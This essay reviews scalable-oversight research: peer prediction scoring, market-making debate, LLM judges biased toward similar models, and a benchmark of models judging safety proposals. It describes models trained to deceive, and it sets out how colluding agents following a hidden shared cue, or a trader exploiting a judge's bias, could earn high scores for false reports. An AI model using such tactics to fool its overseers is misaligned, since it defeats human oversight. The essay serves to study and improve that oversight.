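If B had called the program sound, A would have scored ln(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. Hanson's market maker pays traders by the same formula, but this method uses B's report in place of a real event's outcome, so nobody has to find out whether the program is flawed. The expert doesn't have to understand the program either, as long as it can accurately estimate how A's reports relate to B's.

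The table shows what A can expect if B is honest and the expert takes A's reports at face value.

| A reports | Chance that B's report matches | A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| what it believes | 80% | 0.19 |
| a random answer | 50% | −0.22 |
| the opposite of what it believes | 20% | −0.64 |

Subtracting the expert's earlier prediction also prevents the reviewers from earning points by agreeing on something obvious. If both call every program sound, the expert soon predicts this with certainty in advance, and each reviewer scores ln(1/1), which is zero.

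### A small expert and much larger models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. An expert model read three earlier questions with two participants' answers to each, followed by a new question and the first participant's answer. The software then calculated the probability the expert assigned to the second participant's exact answer. It repeated the calculation with the first participant's answers removed, and the score was the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. Answers were typically several hundred words long, so most of the score came from the reasoning rather than the final answer.

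The main experiment tested whether training on such scores could make a deceptive model truthful again. Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then collected answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. An expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers, and the researchers trained the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, without using the answer key.

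This training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a model that graded the answers directly, even one with 7 billion parameters. But three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest, so the expert only had to pick out a deceptive minority.

In a second set of experiments, Qiu and colleagues had copies of one model answer either honestly or deceptively, and measured how well the scores distinguished the honest copies from the deceptive ones. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 0.135 and 7 billion. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the gap in size grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size.

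Qiu and colleagues explain this result by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness, but a weaker juror has to rely on the witness. Honest testimony then makes the juror's predictions much better, and false testimony makes them much worse. The difference between the scores for honest and false testimony therefore grows as the juror gets weaker.

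The result held when the participants came from different model families, when half of them were deceptive, and when ordinary training on human feedback had taught the deceptive model to mislead people. But the expert's size does not fully explain how well the method works. An expert with 0.36 billion parameters gave the honest copy of Qwen2.5-7B a higher score than the deceptive copy on 79% of questions. With Qwen2.5-3B as the expert, which was also smaller than the participants, the honest copy scored higher on only 44%. Even with a good expert, the score on a single question is often wrong, so an overseer would need to average scores over many questions.

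Judging whether an answer is honest is also a different task from judging whether it is correct. The next table shows how scores correlate with correctness for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the signs and the trend matter more than the exact sizes.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
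| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest experts, correct answers tended to get lower scores than incorrect ones, so an overseer who picked the wrong expert would reward mistakes. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying out several experts on tasks with known answers. This is sensible, but the method was meant to work without known answers, and the best expert for exam questions may not be the best one for work that nobody can check. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

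### Falsehoods that agents share

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under peer prediction, meaning that no agent can gain by lying if the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. Neither result rules out the agents all telling the same lie.

Suppose reviewers A and B both report the opposite of what they believe. Their reports still match 80% of the time, so each report predicts the other as well as before. If the expert has learned from past reports how often the two match, A and B get the same reward as honest reviewers. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that lying together can't earn a higher reward than honesty.

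Reviewers can earn a higher reward from a coordinated lie if they have something else to coordinate on. For example, they might report a flaw whenever a program has an even number of lines, so that their reports always match. If the expert noticed that the reports match but not why, seeing one report would raise the expert's probability for the other from 50% to 100%.

| What both reviewers do | Average score |
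|---|---|
| report what they believe | 0.19 |
| report the opposite | 0.19 |
| call every program sound | 0 |
| follow a hidden cue that both can see | 0.69 |

The proof does not cover the last case, because it assumes that each agent's report depends only on its own private answer. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not address collusion.

Agents can earn high peer prediction scores for false reports without conspiring. In the theorem, an agent is honest if it reports what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. If two reviewers run on models that overlook the same kind of flaw, their mistaken reports predict each other well and score highly. Such shared mistakes are common in voting panels of language models, and peer prediction cannot distinguish them from shared knowledge.

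Qiu and colleagues tested collusion only by changing the number of deceptive participants. When the expert had 7 billion parameters and two or three of the four participants were deceptive, the deceptive participants scored higher than the honest ones. When the expert had 0.36 billion parameters, the honest participants still scored higher against two deceptive ones, but results were mixed against three. The deceptive participants shared a prompt that told them to be convincing and false, but they had not agreed on what to say. Participants that had agreed might do better.

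Another assumption is that all the agents start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu and colleagues relax it by drawing many varied participants and experts from one population, but their formula requires a very large pool. Suppose a question has four options, learning one agent's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and two agents' probabilities for an answer never differ by more than that factor. The formula then requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts for a 95% chance that no agent can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not explain its success.

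### Rewarding arguments that change a judge's mind

In peer prediction, agents have no reason to persuade the overseer. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a method that relies on persuasion. One model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model tries to write something that will leave the person's view as far as possible from that prediction.

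Suppose the first model predicts that the person will end up 70% confident that a program is safe. The second model points out a suspicious line, and the person's confidence falls to 40%. A further argument, that the program never runs that line, might raise it to 60%. The first model does best if its initial prediction already accounts for all such arguments, so that no further argument can shift it. It acts like a market maker quoting a price, and the second model like a trader looking for a price that is wrong.

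Hubinger's procedure resembles a prediction market but rewards its participants differently. A trader who moves Hanson's market in the wrong direction loses money once the outcome is known. In Hubinger's procedure, no outcome ever settles the question, so the second model gains as much from a falsehood as from an equally convincing truth. At best, the prediction converges on what the person would believe after hearing the most persuasive arguments available. That belief will be true only if the person can tell good arguments from bad ones.

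In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified version in which a language model replaced the person. The model playing the market maker made a claim, gave its reasons and stated a probability. A second copy of the same model, the trader, wrote an argument meant to move that probability as far as possible. The market maker then reconsidered its judgment using all the arguments so far. They repeated this until the market maker's last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another or it had given ten judgments. The trader made no trades, and only the market maker could set the probability.

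The researchers ran 16 models on five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and moral judgment, and compared each market maker's last answer with its first. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 comparisons and fell in 22. The seven Qwen models gained between 6 and 10 percentage points on average, depending on the test. The GPT and Llama models gained about 1 to 5 points on average on four tests and lost slightly on the fifth, which concerned justice. The largest gain was 20 points, for Qwen 14B on the justice test. gpt-oss-20B lost accuracy on four of the five tests.

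These gains may not all come from the trader, since a model might improve just by reconsidering its answer several times. Gho and colleagues also compared market making with debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. They report that market making was up to 8% more accurate, though debate sometimes improved more over its own baseline.

The experiment is weak evidence about overseeing stronger models, because the judge and the trader were equally capable copies of one model. Such a trader is unlikely to point out a mistake it would make itself. Gho and colleagues also assumed that both copies acted in good faith, and they acknowledge that rewarding a trader for changing the judge's mind could encourage deceptive arguments. A weak judge facing a stronger, dishonest trader would be a much harder test.

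### Judges that favour models like themselves

Developers more often skip such schemes and ask a language model to grade other models' work. Because models tend to favour their own answers, developers usually choose a different model as the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this precaution is not enough, because judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

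They measured similarity by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would lead one to expect:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option a little over 1% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. Goel and colleagues' version of the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

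Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade written answers from 39 models to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Judges tended to give higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve better grades. After they adjusted for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% correct, against 41%).

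This is likely because a judge can't recognise a mistake that it would make itself. The study can't establish this, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities. Whatever the cause, a model's grade depends partly on which judge grades it.

Differences between models also help when a weaker model trains a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. The gains were largest where the larger and smaller models had initially made different mistakes. However, the smaller models had first trained on correct answers for each task, and such answers would not be available for work that nobody can check.

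Such differences may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but in 2026 Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulated traders. If this continues, overseers will have fewer independent judges to choose from just as mistakes become harder for people to notice.

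### Judging safety research

A judge's mistakes are easiest to miss on questions with no answer key, such as which of two research proposals is better. AI developers may want help with that question if they hand over safety research to AI. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers per proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion and had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often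 a proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice on 77% of these pairs, or 83% by a stricter measure that covers only 50 of them.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, and the worst agreed on 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so nearly all the models were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

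These scores measure agreement with experts, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to the better research. Baig and colleagues found signs that low scores reflect poor judgment, though a model with better judgment than the experts would also disagree with them. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models most affected tended to score lowest.

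The models also paid too much attention to the question that had prompted a proposal. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on how well a proposal answered that question. Yet the models' stated reasons suggest that the question drove 42% of their verdicts when both proposals answered the same one. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

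A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the reader pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is reasonable, because Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to think for longer and might do better still with more help. But the other models Baig and colleagues tested this way did not improve consistently.

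Models do much better at research when experiments can show whether an idea works. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each problem. Anthropic reported that AI agents found better ways to reduce measurable alignment failures, such as deception, than experienced researchers had suggested. The models in these studies could try something, see the result and try again, but a judge on TASTE gets no such feedback.

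### Why more of these judges would not help

Adding judges would not necessarily improve these results. Condorcet's theorem implies that, even if the judges err independently, a panel is no more accurate than one judge when each is right half the time, and less accurate when each is right less often.

Adding weak judges to a better one is also a mistake. If a judge that is right 60% of the time votes with eight independent judges that are right 50% of the time, the majority is right only about 53% of the time, because the eight random votes usually outweigh the better judge's. The overseer could give the better judge more weight, but would need labelled cases to identify it. On TASTE, 92 labelled cases were barely enough to show that Fable 5 did better than chance.

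An overseer could make use of a reliably wrong judge by reversing its verdicts, so a judge that is right 40% of the time would become right 60% of the time. Confirming that the judge is reliably wrong would also require labelled cases, and far more than 92, since a score of 41% on so few pairs could easily be bad luck. Even then, the reversal might fail on a new kind of proposal.

Asking Fable 5 to vote many times would help only if its errors were random. Its poor results on pairs of proposals that answer the same question suggest that many of its errors are systematic, so a majority vote would probably repeat them. Judges from other developers might share the same bias, since models in general did worse on those pairs.

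Peer prediction would not correct this kind of bias either. If two judges both prefer whichever proposal answers the question more directly, their verdicts predict each other, and both earn high scores. In market making, a trader could exploit the bias by arguing that a weak proposal answers the question perfectly. Hiding the question did help, because it removed a cause of the error, but Baig and colleagues could tell that it helped only by comparing the models' verdicts with those of human experts.
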